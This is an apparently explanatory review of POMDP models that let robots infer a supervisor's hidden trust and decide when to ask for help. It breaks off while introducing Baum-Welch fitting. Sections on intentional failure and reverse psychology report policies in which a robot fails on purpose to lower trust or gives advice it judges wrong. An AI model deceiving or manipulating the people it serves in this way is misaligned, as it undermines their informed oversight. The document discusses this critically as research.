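# Deciding when a system should ask for help or explain itself, using POMDP models of user trust

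## Why asking and explaining depend on trust the system cannot see

Many robots and decision aids work under a person who can overrule them at any moment. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) studies a typical case in which a mobile robot with an arm collects objects from grocery shelves while a supervisor watches live video with a joystick at hand. Some objects are in the open, but others are behind an obstacle, where the arm may hit something or fail to get the object safely into the bin.

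When the robot comes to one of these hard items, it can attempt it. The attempt may fail, or a supervisor who expects it to fail may take over when it would have succeeded. Asking for help avoids both problems, but the supervisor then has to steer the arm and fetch the object, which takes time and effort on every request. Many decision aids, unlike the shelf robot, can also explain themselves by showing the person what the sensors have picked up or why the system recommends what it does. Explanations take up attention. According to *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020), greater transparency (the amount and usefulness of the information a system gives) often raises trust, but it can also raise workload (the mental effort the interaction demands). Information that people cannot interpret or act on may even lower trust.

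Which option is best depends on the supervisor. If the supervisor is content to let the robot work, an attempt has a fair chance of getting the object into the bin. A supervisor who expects the robot to fail will probably reach for the joystick, and then the attempt gains little. These two people differ mainly in how much they trust the robot, which it cannot sense directly and has to infer from what they do. The usual mathematical tool for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which models a system that makes repeated choices while part of the situation is hidden and must be inferred from observations.

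### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an action

The models use the definition of trust from *Trust in Automation*, a human-factors review by Lee and See (2004). There, trust is a person's attitude that an agent (here the system) will help achieve their goals in a situation that is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. Uncertainty and vulnerability matter because, when nothing can go wrong, a wary person and a trusting one have little reason to behave differently, so an observer can learn little about their trust from their behaviour.

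Reliance and intervention are behaviours: a person relies on a system by letting it carry on, and intervenes by taking over without being asked. With a decision aid that only recommends, the matching behaviour is compliance, or accepting the recommendation. Lee and See describe a chain in which beliefs about the system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention shapes behaviour. Trust is the attitude, so other factors can still change what the person does. Someone may trust a system but have no time to engage it. Workload, perceived risk and confidence in one's own skill all affect the intention to rely, and operators sometimes accept worse performance for a while to learn how a system behaves. A takeover is therefore evidence of low trust, but far from proof of it.

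Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is rejecting what it could usefully do. These standard terms go back to Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation*. As an example of misuse, Lee and See give the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of disuse is the paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

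Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Trust above the system's ability is overtrust, which tends to lead to misuse, and trust below it is distrust, which tends to lead to disuse. Calibrating someone's trust may therefore mean lowering it or making it more specific, since a robot that is reliable in the open but unreliable behind obstacles warrants a different degree of trust in each place. A single trust variable cannot represent that difference, but models that use one partly account for it by letting the person's reaction depend on the difficulty of the task as well as on trust.

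Trust also changes with use, so one choice affects the next. Lee and See describe a closed loop in which people learn to trust automation largely by watching it work, so a system that nobody uses has little chance to earn trust. They suggest that a small initial difference can lead one operator to use the automation and come to trust it, while another stays with manual control. In the shelf task, a supervisor who takes over early never finds out whether the robot would have succeeded.

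### What a confidence rule leaves out

Most asking rules used in practice do not account for the user's trust. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) observes that many practical systems raise an alert at a fixed threshold, such as when the robot's speed has stayed below a limit for a set time. More refined rules measure the system's uncertainty about its own next step. One example is KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model, described in the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026). The planner scores the candidate actions, and a statistical procedure called conformal prediction uses calibration examples to decide which ones remain plausible. The robot proceeds if only one remains and asks for help if several do. *INSIGHT* (2025) presents a related approach for models that turn images and instructions into robot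 movements, in which uncertainty in individual pieces of the model's output triggers a request for help.

These are reasonable ways to detect when the robot is in difficulty, but they rely on the robot's scores. Under a rule such as "ask when confidence is low", the robot makes the same choice in the same scene whoever is supervising. Sometimes this does no harm, because attempting an item in the open may well be right however much the supervisor trusts the robot. The rule performs worse when an attempt is worth making with one supervisor but wasted with another, and the loss grows when the robot's choice affects how the same person will react to the next item.

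Trust is only one of the facts about a supervisor that the system cannot see. Jiang and colleagues object that fixed thresholds often ignore the difficulty of the surroundings, the robot's abilities and the effectiveness of past human interventions. The hidden part of their own model covers the operator's expertise and whether help is likely to improve progress.

Questionnaires can measure trust between blocks of an experiment, but Akash and colleagues point out that a system cannot keep interrupting people with them in real use. They instead use behaviour, which is available at every step and takes no extra effort to collect. They take compliance as a sign of trust and response time as a sign of workload.

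### The parts of a POMDP

*Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (Krishnamurthy, 2015) builds up to the POMDP from a simpler model, the Markov chain. A Markov chain moves randomly between states, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one. If a decision-maker's actions can change those probabilities, the chain becomes a Markov decision process (MDP). If the state is hidden and can be observed only through noise, the chain becomes a hidden Markov model. A POMDP has both actions and a hidden state.

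Seven components specify it completely.

| Component | Meaning | For the shelf robot |
|---|---|---|
| States, $S$ | Whatever about the present situation bears on what happens next | The supervisor's trust, which is hidden, and the difficulty of the item, which is visible |
| Actions, $A$ | The system's options | Attempt or ask |
| Observations, $O$ | What the system registers | The supervisor relies or intervenes |
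| Transition probabilities, $P(s' \mid s,a)$ | How likely each next state $s'$ is after action $a$ in state $s$ | How trust shifts after an attempt or a request |
| Observation probabilities, $P(o \mid s,a)$ | How likely observation $o$ is in state $s$ under action $a$ | How often a trusting or a wary supervisor takes over |
| Reward, $R(s,a)$ | A number for how good the immediate result is | Credit for collected objects, a penalty for failures |
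| Discount factor, $\gamma$ | A number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards | How much the rest of the shelf counts beside this item |

In the trust models, the transition probabilities for trust are called the trust dynamics. The probabilities that the person relies on the system or intervenes, given their trust and the task, are called the human action model.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in every situation the system can meet. The aim is a policy that makes the expected discounted total reward as large as possible:

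$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $E$ is the average over all possible outcomes. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), the standard introduction to the subject in artificial intelligence, explains that discounting gives the same total as if the task had a chance of $1-\gamma$ of ending after every step. When $\gamma$ is near 1, the robot can accept less reward now to build trust that brings more reward many items later. Building trust is pointless when $\gamma$ is near 0, because only the present item matters.

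An MDP would be much easier to solve, but it requires the system to know the current state exactly. A designer could turn the shelf problem into an MDP by dropping trust from the state and using the average supervisor's behaviour instead. This gives a trust-agnostic policy, which uses only the task and average human behaviour. Alternatively, the designer could treat the most likely trust level as known. Kaelbling and colleagues warn that this is not enough in general, because a good decision depends on how uncertain the system is as well as on its best guess. A trust-aware policy bases its choices on a full probability distribution over trust.

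### Updating the belief about trust

That distribution is the belief, and $b_t(s)$ is the probability the system assigns to hidden state $s$ just before item $t$. The system takes action $a_t$, the person responds with $o_t$, and the item ends in some outcome $e_{t+1}$, such as a success or a collision. The system then updates its belief in two steps, both of which take the visible facts about the task as given.

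The system starts by correcting the belief in the light of what the person did, using Bayes' rule:

$$\tilde b_t(s)=\frac{P(o_t\mid s,a_t)\,b_t(s)}{\sum_{u}P(o_t\mid u,a_t)\,b_t(u)}$$

The numerator multiplies the old probability of $s$ by the chance that a person in state $s$ would have acted as this person did. The denominator adds up the same product over every possible state $u$, so that the corrected probabilities sum to 1. The tilde marks the belief about the person's trust at the time they acted.

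The system then moves the belief forward, because the outcome may have changed that trust:

$$b_{t+1}(s')=\sum_{s}P(s'\mid s,a_t,e_{t+1})\,\tilde b_t(s)$$

Each term is the probability that the person was in state $s$, times the probability that the event took them from $s$ to $s'$. The shelf model needs no further correction for the outcome, because once the person has relied or taken over, the chance of success depends on the task and no longer on their trust.

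With only two levels of trust, high and low, the belief shrinks to a single number $b$, the probability that trust is high, and the two steps become

$$\tilde b=\frac{p_H\,b}{p_H\,b+p_L(1-b)},\qquad b'=h\,\tilde b+\ell\,(1-\tilde b)$$

The human action model supplies $p_H$ and $p_L$, the probabilities of the observed action under high and low trust. The trust dynamics supply $h$, the probability that high trust stays high after this event, and $\ell$, the probability that low trust turns high. The correction is easier to read as odds:

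$$\frac{\tilde b}{1-\tilde b}=\frac{p_H}{p_L}\times\frac{b}{1-b}$$

What the system learns from the person's action depends only on the ratio $p_H/p_L$. Suppose the robot attempts a hard item and the supervisor takes over. Wary supervisors do this more often than trusting ones, so the ratio is below 1 and the belief that trust is high falls. If the supervisor lets the attempt run, the belief rises. On an easy item, nearly everyone lets the robot carry on, so the ratio for reliance is close to 1 and the belief barely moves. In the model of Mangalindan and colleagues, a supervisor who receives a request always helps, whatever their trust. The ratio is then exactly 1, so the response gives no information about trust, though asking may still change trust through $h$ and $\ell$.

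Textbooks usually move the belief forward before correcting it. Kaelbling and colleagues use this order because their observation depends on the state that the action leads to, and Akash and colleagues follow it too. Here the correction comes first because the shelf supervisor reacts to the robot before seeing what happens to the item, with the trust they held at that moment. Kaelbling and colleagues note that neither order can express more than the other, since a larger state space can turn one version into the other.

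Leaving out a step is more serious. The formula that Mangalindan and colleagues print contains only the forward step, so it omits the inference that someone who takes over probably had low trust already. A takeover can still lower the estimate of trust through the trust dynamics, because they count it as a bad experience with the robot.

Whether the hidden variable should be called "trust" is a separate question. In the first version of the shelf study, *On Trust-aware Assistance-seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava describe it as the person's perception of how well the robot will perform, which is narrower than an attitude about one's goals. The label does not affect the mathematics, and any lasting trait that made people intervene more, such as enjoying the joystick, could end up in the same variable. Lee and See warned against this confusion when they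 separated trust from the behaviour it influences. Calling the variable trust requires evidence from outside the model, such as people's reports of their own trust.

### Solving the model

The belief has a convenient property. If the model is right, the current belief contains everything in the history of actions and observations that is relevant to later choices, so a policy can go from belief to action without remembering anything else. The value of a belief is the expected discounted reward from that point on under the best policy, and it satisfies

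$$V(b)=\max_{a}\left[R(b,a)+\gamma\sum_{o}P(o\mid b,a)\,V(b'_{a,o})\right]$$

$R(b,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ averaged over the hidden states, $o$ now covers everything the system observes next, including the outcome, and $b'_{a,o}$ is the updated belief. Solving a POMDP means finding a policy that achieves this value from every belief.

Kaelbling and colleagues show the form of the solution when the system plans a fixed number of steps ahead. One complete plan might be "attempt this item; if the supervisor takes over, ask on the next one, and otherwise attempt again". At any belief between certain low trust and certain high trust, a plan's value is the weighted average of its values in those two cases, so each plan is a straight line when plotted against $b$. The best available value at each belief, $V$, is given by the highest line there. $V$ is therefore made of straight segments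 whose slopes increase with $b$. The range from 0 to 1 divides into intervals, each with one best first action.

The number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of steps, and most large POMDPs are impractical to solve exactly. A problem with two trust levels and two actions is small enough for a computer to handle by dividing the belief range into a fine grid.

A threshold policy is the simplest form a solution can take. For a given kind of item, the system asks for help when its belief that trust is high is below a threshold, and attempts the item when the belief is above it. Krishnamurthy explains that if the best action can change in only one direction as the belief rises, a policy with two actions must have a single threshold, so the designer only has to find its value. This holds only when the rewards and probabilities meet certain conditions. Otherwise, the best action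 could switch from attempting to asking and back again as the belief rises, and a designer who had assumed one threshold would miss this.

### Choices that pay off later

A trust threshold looks much like a confidence threshold, but it is derived from a value equation that counts later rewards along with the immediate one. The equation has no separate term for information. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that a POMDP does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because nearly every action does some of both. For example, stopping to ask a question also delays the robot, and driving into a dead end also gives it information.

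The robot learns about a person's trust and influences it in different steps of the belief update. In the correction step, one reaction moves the robot's belief towards "probably trusting" and the other towards "probably wary", but averaged over the possible reactions, the corrected belief equals the belief before the correction. Because the value curve bends upward, the average value after the correction is at least as high as before, and it is often higher because the robot can fit its later choices to the person it turns out to have. Any expected change in trust itself comes from the forward step, when a success or a well-timed request makes a wary supervisor less wary.

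Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, distinguish exploration, meaning actions that reveal or change trust so that later actions bring more reward, from exploitation, which collects reward now. When their table-clearing robot ignored trust and reached first for the most valuable object, a wine glass, people took over unnecessarily. They also found that maximising trust does not always give the best team performance. The model's reward is for the task, so raising trust is useful only to the extent that it improves the work. When a supervisor trusts the robot too much, lowering that trust may be better.

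## Specifying what the system tracks, does, observes and is rewarded for

Before a computer can search for a trust-aware policy, a designer has to specify each part of the POMDP. The table-clearing robot is a good example because its designers published their choices and the data behind them. *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model with a robot that never fails. The extended version lets the robot fail, sometimes on purpose.

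### The table-clearing model

A robot and a person clear three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. At each step the robot reaches for one of the remaining objects. The person sees which one, then either lets the robot carry on or intervenes and moves the object themselves. The team's reward depends on the object and on what happens to it.

| Outcome | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
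|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person intervenes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A dropped bottle does no harm, since it is sealed and the person can pick it up, but the fish spills and the glass breaks. A success is rewarded more than an intervention because it saves the person effort. The team's maximum total reward is 8.

The visible part of the state is the set of objects still on the table. The hidden part is harder to choose. In principle a person's reaction could depend on everything that has happened so far, and the number of possible histories multiplies with every step. Chen and colleagues let a single number, trust, stand in for the whole history:

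$$P(\text{rely}\mid x_t,a_t,\text{history})\approx P(\text{rely}\mid x_t,a_t,\theta_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the visible state, $a_t$ is the robot's current action and $\theta_t$ is trust on a scale from 1 to 7. In this model, two people who trust the robot equally react in the same way, even if they have seen different things. Trust changes only in response to the latest event, such as "the robot moved the can" or "the person took over the glass". *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021) uses the same two components, trust dynamics and a model of takeovers, for a driver supervising an automated car.

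To fit the model, Chen and colleagues recruited 231 people online and kept 222 after removing incomplete records and people who failed an attention check. The participants knew the rewards. For each object, they watched a video of the robot reaching for it, chose whether to intervene, and then watched the outcome. At the start and after every object, they answered four questions from Muir's standard trust questionnaire about how predictable the robot was, how far they could count on it, whether it would cope with similar situations, and how much they trusted it overall. The trust score was the average of their answers. The robot always succeeded in one session and often failed in another.

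The trust dynamics are linear. After each event, the new trust level is a multiple of the old one plus a constant and random noise, with separate values for each combination of object and outcome. In the fitted model, trust rises after a success and falls after a failure, and people who trusted the robot more lose more trust when it fails. An intervention leaves trust unchanged or slightly lower.

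The human action model has two steps. Trust first sets $q$, the person's own estimate of the chance that the robot will succeed with this object. The person then weighs the possible rewards:

$$P(\text{rely})=S\big(q\,r_{\text{success}}+(1-q)\,r_{\text{failure}}\big),\qquad S(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function $S$ turns any number into a probability, and it equals one half at zero. The reward for intervening is zero, so a person is more likely than not to leave the glass to the robot only if $q$ is above 75%. The threshold is 67% for the can and zero for a bottle. The next table applies the formula to a wary person who thinks the robot has a 60% chance of success with every object, and to a trusting person who thinks it has a 90% chance.

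| Person's estimate of success | Relies on bottle | Relies on can | Relies on glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 90% | 71% | 80% | 86% |

Trust makes a large difference for the glass and almost none for the bottles. Because a bottle is worth only 0 or 1, the probability of relying on the robot with a bottle stays between 50% and 73% under the formula, so even someone who trusts the robot completely takes over at least 27% of the time. Multiplying every reward by ten would change the model's predictions of how people behave, whereas in an ordinary POMDP it would leave the best policy unchanged.

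To test whether including trust improves the model, Chen and colleagues fitted a second model in which $q$ never changes. The trust model fits better, with a log-likelihood of −153.37 against −156.40 (closer to zero is better). The 2018 paper gives the same two figures for its 76 usable participants, so they probably describe the first session only. The gain is about 3 units, but the trust model has at least three more free parameters. Akaike's criterion, a common correction, subtracts one unit for each extra parameter, which cancels the gain. The statistical case for including trust is therefore weak in this comparison, although the recorded choices show that interventions on the glass dropped sharply among people who reported the highest trust.

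A program called SARSOP then computes the policy before the task begins. It saves computation by concentrating on the beliefs the robot could reach while acting well. Chen and colleagues put its limit at around 100,000 states, or roughly nine objects on the table. For larger problems, a designer can use a solver that plans during the task from the current belief alone.

### Why the robot moves the bottles first

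When the robot always succeeds, the trust-aware policy moves the three bottles first, then the can, and finally the glass. Reaching for the glass earns an average reward of 0.43 with the wary person in the table above, who usually intervenes, and 2.57 with the trusting person. A bottle earns about 0.65 with the wary person and 0.71 with the trusting one, so the robot loses little by moving the bottles while trust is low. Wary people still let it try most of the bottles, which gives them a chance to see it succeed. Delaying the glass by four steps reduces its value by only about 4%, because the discount factor is 0.99.

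Chen and colleagues tested this policy against a trust-agnostic robot that took the objects in order of value, first the glass, then the can, then the bottles. The robot succeeded every time in both conditions, but participants did not know that it would. They filled in the trust questionnaire throughout, but the trust-aware robot did not use their answers. One experiment took place online with recorded videos and the other in a laboratory, where people pressed a button to stop a real robot arm.

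| | Online, 201 people | Real robot, 20 people |
|---|---|---|
| Group sizes (trust-aware, trust-agnostic) | 101, 100 | 10, 10 |
| Interventions on the can | 54% lower | 100% lower (none) |
| Interventions on the glass | 31% lower | 71% lower |
| Test of total reward | F(1,199) = 7.81, p = 0.006 | F(1,18) = 11.22, p = 0.004 |
| Effect size, Cohen's d | 0.4 | 1.5 |

The percentages are relative to the trust-agnostic group. Cohen's d is the difference between the two group averages divided by the spread within the groups. The trust-aware robot earned significantly more in both experiments. Chen and colleagues suggest that the effect was larger in the laboratory because some online participants paid little attention and none faced a real robot. The laboratory estimate of d is imprecise because each group had only ten people. Its rough 95% interval is 0.5 to 2.5, compared with 0.1 to 0.7 online.

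Average trust rose similarly in both groups, even though people intervened more often with the trust-agnostic robot. A success seems to raise trust more when it comes early, and the trust-agnostic robot, which began with the glass and the can, had its most impressive successes at the start when people did not intervene. The trust-aware robot's advantage therefore came from attempting the risky objects at a better time, rather than from gaining more trust by the end.

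The experiments support putting easy objects first more strongly than they support the belief calculation. No group worked with a robot that followed the fixed order "bottles, can, glass" without estimating anything. Such a robot would have made the same moves as the trust-aware one in the published sample run. To show that tracking trust is useful in itself, an experiment would need people whose trust differed enough for the robot to treat them differently.

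### Failing on purpose

The robot has more reason to adapt when it is likely to fail. In a simulation, Chen and colleagues gave the robot a 90% chance of dropping the glass. An attempt is then worth $0.1\times3-0.9\times9=-7.8$ on average if the person doesn't intervene and 0 if they do, so the robot does better if the person steps in. If it has no way to lower trust, the best policy is to reach for the glass first, before any successes have made the person more trusting.

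They then added an action that lets the robot fail intentionally with any object, and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 to 0.3. Under these settings, the policy starts with the can as a test. If the person intervenes, the robot infers that trust is already low and moves on to the glass without failing on purpose. If the person doesn't intervene, the robot infers that trust is high and drops the bottles on purpose. The person is then likely to take over when the robot reaches for the glass.

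The cut in the bottle reward matters because it reduces what the system loses by deliberately dropping a bottle. Ignoring the effects on other objects, dropping one is worthwhile if it raises the probability that the person rescues the glass by at least the bottle's reward divided by 7.8. That threshold is 13 percentage points at a reward of 1, but only 4 at 0.3. The behaviour follows from the model's arithmetic and depends on one object being very risky and others being nearly worthless.

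Chen and colleagues compared this performance-maximising policy with one that maximises trust. The trust-maximising robot reaches for the glass first, when the person is most likely to intervene, because a likely failure with the glass would damage trust. Over 10,000 simulated runs of each policy, the performance-maximising robot averaged −1.33 and the trust-maximising one −1.67. The effect size is small (0.1). The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but almost any difference would be with that many runs.

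Nobody has tested the deliberate failures on the people the model describes. The trust dynamics come from participants who had no reason to think a failure was staged, and Chen and colleagues assume that people do not expect the robot to deceive them. Someone who noticed that the robot dropped only the cheap objects might judge it quite differently. A spoken warning would be more honest and would avoid the ethical problem of manipulating people's trust, but this arm cannot speak. Chen and colleagues add that people may ignore a warning after a long run of good performance, as some drivers do with Tesla's Autopilot.

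### Two trust levels or many

The seven levels in the table-clearing model come from the questionnaire. The shelf-robot model of Mangalindan and colleagues has two, high and low. The number of levels affects how much data the designer needs. With two levels, the trust dynamics require two probabilities for each kind of event ($h$ and $\ell$ in the belief update), or 18 for the nine kinds of event in the table-clearing task (three objects with three outcomes each). With seven levels and no further assumptions, they require 42 for each kind of event, or 378 in all. Chen and colleagues reduce this to 27 by assuming a linear rule, which has three numbers for each kind of event.

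A two-level model cannot distinguish moderate trust from uncertainty about trust. A belief of 50% could mean that the person is halfway between wary and trusting, or that the system is uncertain which they are. The difference can affect which action is best, because a test such as reaching for the can may be informative when the system is uncertain, but less so when it has already established that trust is moderate. With seven levels, the belief can peak in the middle if trust is moderate and spread across the whole scale if the system is uncertain.

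Other models treat trust as continuous. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) uses linear equations for trust and for the person's engagement in a second task. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, keep two running totals, $\alpha$ for good experiences and $\beta$ for bad ones, and take expected trust to be $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. In their simulations, a success adds 10 to $\alpha$ and a failure adds 20 to $\beta$. With totals of 100 and 50, trust is 0.67. One success would raise it to 0.69, and one failure would lower it to 0.59. The same events would move trust about half as far if the totals were 200 and 100, which also give 0.67.

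Researchers have found that failures affect trust more than successes do and that opinions settle with experience. The running totals reproduce both findings. A single trust level cannot represent the second, because it doesn't record how much experience it is based on. Since failures weigh more in this model, trust in a robot that is right 90% of the time eventually settles at $9/(9+2)$, or 0.82, somewhat lower than the robot's record warrants.

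The table-clearing data also suggest that early successes affect trust more than later ones. Chen and colleagues therefore fitted a second version of the trust dynamics to the laboratory data, with separate values for the first two steps and the last three. Under the resulting policy, the robot moves the can second instead of fourth to take advantage of the larger early effect. Adding the step number to the state requires little extra computation because the robot can observe it directly. However, the estimates come from only 20 people, and no experiment has compared the two policies.

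### One hidden variable or several

People may take over for reasons that have little to do with trust, so some models track a second hidden variable. Akash and colleagues add workload. *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics* (Williams, Yuh and Jain, 2023) adds self-confidence, meaning the person's confidence in their own ability to do the task. In that model, trust and self-confidence are each either low or high, which makes four hidden states, and each variable can influence how the other changes.

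Their data come from an online game in which people steer a penguin past six obstacles with the mouse. Before each of ten rounds, the players chose whether to switch on an assistant. The assistant simply scaled their mouse movements by a factor between 0.7 and 1.5, so it could help an overactive player and hinder a careful one. After each round they rated their trust and self-confidence from 0 to 100. Williams and colleagues kept the data of 340 out of 367 players. The fitted model gives these probabilities of switching the assistant on:

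| | Low self-confidence | High self-confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust | 51% | 10% |
| High trust | 50% | 89% |

These figures mean that switching the assistant on is stronger evidence of trust for a confident player than for an unconfident one. For a confident player, the ratio $p_H/p_L$ in the belief update is $0.892/0.105$, or about 8.5, which raises a 50% belief that trust is high to 89%. For an unconfident player, the ratio is 0.98, and the same belief falls only to 49%. A model that tracked only trust would average over the two groups and use the same ratio for every player.

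The two-variable model also predicts reliance better than an older rule that people rely on automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scores 0.72 and the older rule 0.58. Of the two hidden states, the model identifies trust (0.69) better than self-confidence (0.62).

Some of the model's details need caution. The fitting procedure produces four unnamed states, which Williams and colleagues labelled using reported self-confidence and the expectation that trusting people rely more. Among unconfident players, the two trust states have reliance probabilities of 51% and 50%, which gives little basis for labelling them. In the model, a bad round with medium or strong scaling also almost always moves these players from low trust to high, or from high trust to low. Williams and colleagues explain such shifts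 by whether players blame themselves or the assistant, but the data may instead be insufficient to determine how the two states differ.

The model has 152 free parameters, of which 144 describe how the hidden states change under 18 combinations of performance and assistance. The data from 340 players include 3,060 transitions between rounds, an average of about 43 for each hidden state under each combination. Adding a third two-level variable would double the number of states, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the approach may scale poorly for this reason. They also left out a reward function, so their model estimates what people think but does not yet choose actions.

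Extra variables usually need extra observations. Williams and colleagues feed the self-confidence ratings into the model because the states would be hard to interpret from reliance alone. Asking people for a rating after every round is practical in a game but would be a burden on someone supervising a robot all day. A second variable is worth having when it would change the system's action and the system can routinely observe something that distinguishes that variable from trust.

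### What counts as a good or bad experience

A model of trust dynamics needs a list of events that can change trust. In the table-clearing model, these are successes, failures and interventions, each tied to an object. Guo and colleagues use the correctness of a recommendation. In their simulated mission, a robot scans a site and advises a person whether to put on heavy protective gear, and the advice counts as a success if it matches whether a threat was there. The robot predicts trust only from its record of successes and failures. It does not use the person's choice to follow or ignore its advice as an observation, so it cannot distinguish between two people with the same record, even if one has refused every recommendation.

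Williams and colleagues instead use the person's own results, specifically whether collisions and playing time went up or down since the last round. They also tried absolute performance, but changes in performance predicted trust and reliance better. The drawback is that a slight improvement counts as the same experience for an expert as for a struggling beginner. Including both measures would have added still more parameters.

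Some models also treat communication as an event. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) uses an input-output hidden Markov model (IOHMM) to estimate the effects of the robot's performance and of messages meant to repair trust after a failure, such as promises, denials and explanations. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), a request for help can raise trust.

A policy can change trust only through the events on this list. The table-clearing robot builds trust by succeeding and lowers it by failing because its model includes no other way to change it. If the designer leaves out requests for help, the solver will treat them as having no effect on trust, however much they reassure or annoy real supervisors. Listing an event with the wrong effect is worse. Suppose people take over because they already distrust the robot, but the model treats the takeover itself as damaging trust.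 The policy will then avoid situations that invite takeovers, even where they would do no harm.

### Whether to reward trust

The table-clearing model rewards only the task, but a designer might be tempted to reward trust directly, on the grounds that it is good for the team in the long run. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected task reward under policy $\pi$, and $T(\pi)$ the expected total of some measure of trust. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the task alone and $\pi_\lambda$ the best policy for $J+\lambda T$, where $\lambda$ is a positive weight. Since $\pi_\lambda$ is best for the combined reward,

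$$J(\pi_\lambda)+\lambda T(\pi_\lambda)\ \ge\ J(\pi^*)+\lambda T(\pi^*)$$

which rearranges to

$$0\ \le\ J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_\lambda)\ \le\ \lambda\,\big[T(\pi_\lambda)-T(\pi^*)\big]$$

The left-hand inequality holds because no policy can beat $\pi^*$ at the task. If the model is right, a trust bonus can never improve performance, and whenever it changes the result, it increases trust by reducing task reward. A performance-maximising robot already builds as much trust as is useful for the task. Chen and colleagues found in simulation that a policy optimised for performance achieved significantly more task reward than one optimised for trust, even when the robot never failed.

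The argument for a bonus has to rest on the model being wrong or incomplete. Guo and colleagues tested this by simulating the protective-gear mission over 15 sites with two accounts of how distrustful people behave. In the disuse account, they ignore the robot and use their own judgement, while in the reverse psychology account, they do the opposite of what it recommends. A robot designed to expect reverse psychology and rewarded only for the task exploits this behaviour when trust is low, giving advice it has assessed as wrong so that the person will do the right thing. It also lowers trust further so that the person will more reliably do the opposite of what it recommends.

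To discourage this, they add a bonus for each correct recommendation, the event that raises trust in their model. The bonus starts at about 30 points and shrinks to almost zero by the last site. The results below are for an accurate robot that starts with low trust (0.33), averaged over 10,000 runs. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Robot expects distrustful people to | They actually | Score and final trust, task reward only | Score and final trust, with bonus |
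|---|---|---|---|
| Do the opposite | Do the opposite | −768, 0.22 | −833, 0.35 |
| Do the opposite | Use their own judgement | −809, 0.22 | −763, 0.35 |
| Use their own judgement | Use their own judgement | −711, 0.48 | −713, 0.48 |
| Use their own judgement | Do the opposite | −878, 0.48 | −877, 0.48 |

With the bonus, the robot scores 65 points lower when it correctly expects reverse psychology, as the inequality predicts, and 46 points higher when that expectation is wrong, because the bonus stops it from giving bad advice to people who would have ignored the advice. A robot that expects disuse has no reason to manipulate anyone, so the bonus makes almost no difference. With high initial trust (0.67) and a correct expectation of reverse psychology, the loss falls to 3 points. The bonus protects against a bad human action model, so a designer with good data on how people behave needs it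 less. These results all come from simulation, and the evidence that Guo and colleagues cite for reverse psychology comes from dealings between people, not between people and robots.

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose aiming for trust that is good enough for the task. They describe trust as a combination of capability, predictability and integrity, and they expect that the amount of trust a team needs will change during a mission. If trust falls short, the robot can try to raise it or hand more control to a person so that the task requires less trust. If the robot's abilities no longer suit the task, the team should lower its trust "prudently". They outline a framework but do not explain how to compute a policy for doing this.

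In a POMDP, the other parts of the model determine how much trust is enough, provided that the reward covers everything at stake. Guo and colleagues worry that manipulation will eventually lead people to stop using the robot, but their simulated mission ends after 15 sites and nobody in it can quit. A designer with the same worry could let a distrustful person in the model quit, and reduce the robot's reward to reflect the work it would then lose.

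## Estimating how trust changes from people's behaviour

The shelf model needs 17 probabilities before a computer can work out a policy. One is the chance that a supervisor starts with high trust. Four make up the human action model, which gives the chance that a trusting or a wary supervisor relies on the robot when it attempts an easy or a hard item. The other twelve make up the trust dynamics, with two numbers ($h$ and $\ell$) for each of six events: a successful attempt, a failed attempt or a request for help, each on an easy or a hard item.

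Chen and colleagues asked people about their trust after every object, so they could fit the changes directly. Mangalindan and colleagues fitted their model to behaviour alone and used the survey answers only to check the result. The behavioural data include what the robot did, how the supervisor responded and how each item turned out, but not how much the supervisor trusted the robot. The fitting procedure therefore has to infer when trust was high while estimating how trust changes.

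### Adding inputs to a hidden Markov model

Trust should respond differently to a success and a collision, but in an ordinary hidden Markov model, the chance of moving from one hidden state to another is the same at every step. Bengio and Frasconi, in *An Input Output HMM Architecture*, introduced the input-output hidden Markov model (IOHMM), in which these chances depend on an input that varies from step to step. In the shelf task, the hidden state is trust, and the inputs are the robot's choice, the difficulty of the item and the outcome. The output is whether the supervisor relies on the robot or intervenes.

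The IOHMM has the same trust dynamics and human action model as the POMDP, but no rewards or decisions. After fitting it, the designer can turn it into a POMDP by adding the reward and treating the robot's choice as an action.

Mangalindan and colleagues count both takeovers and failed attempts as bad experiences, so they give them the same input in their model. The model therefore has to use the same pair of probabilities to describe how trust changes after either event.

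### How Baum-Welch fits the probabilities

If researchers could observe trust directly, they could estimate how it changes by counting. To find how often a request makes a wary supervisor trusting, they would count the requests made to wary supervisors and calculate the fraction that led to high trust. Because trust is hidden, the Baum-Welch algorithm uses expected counts instead. It starts with a guess at all the probabilities, then alternates between two steps.

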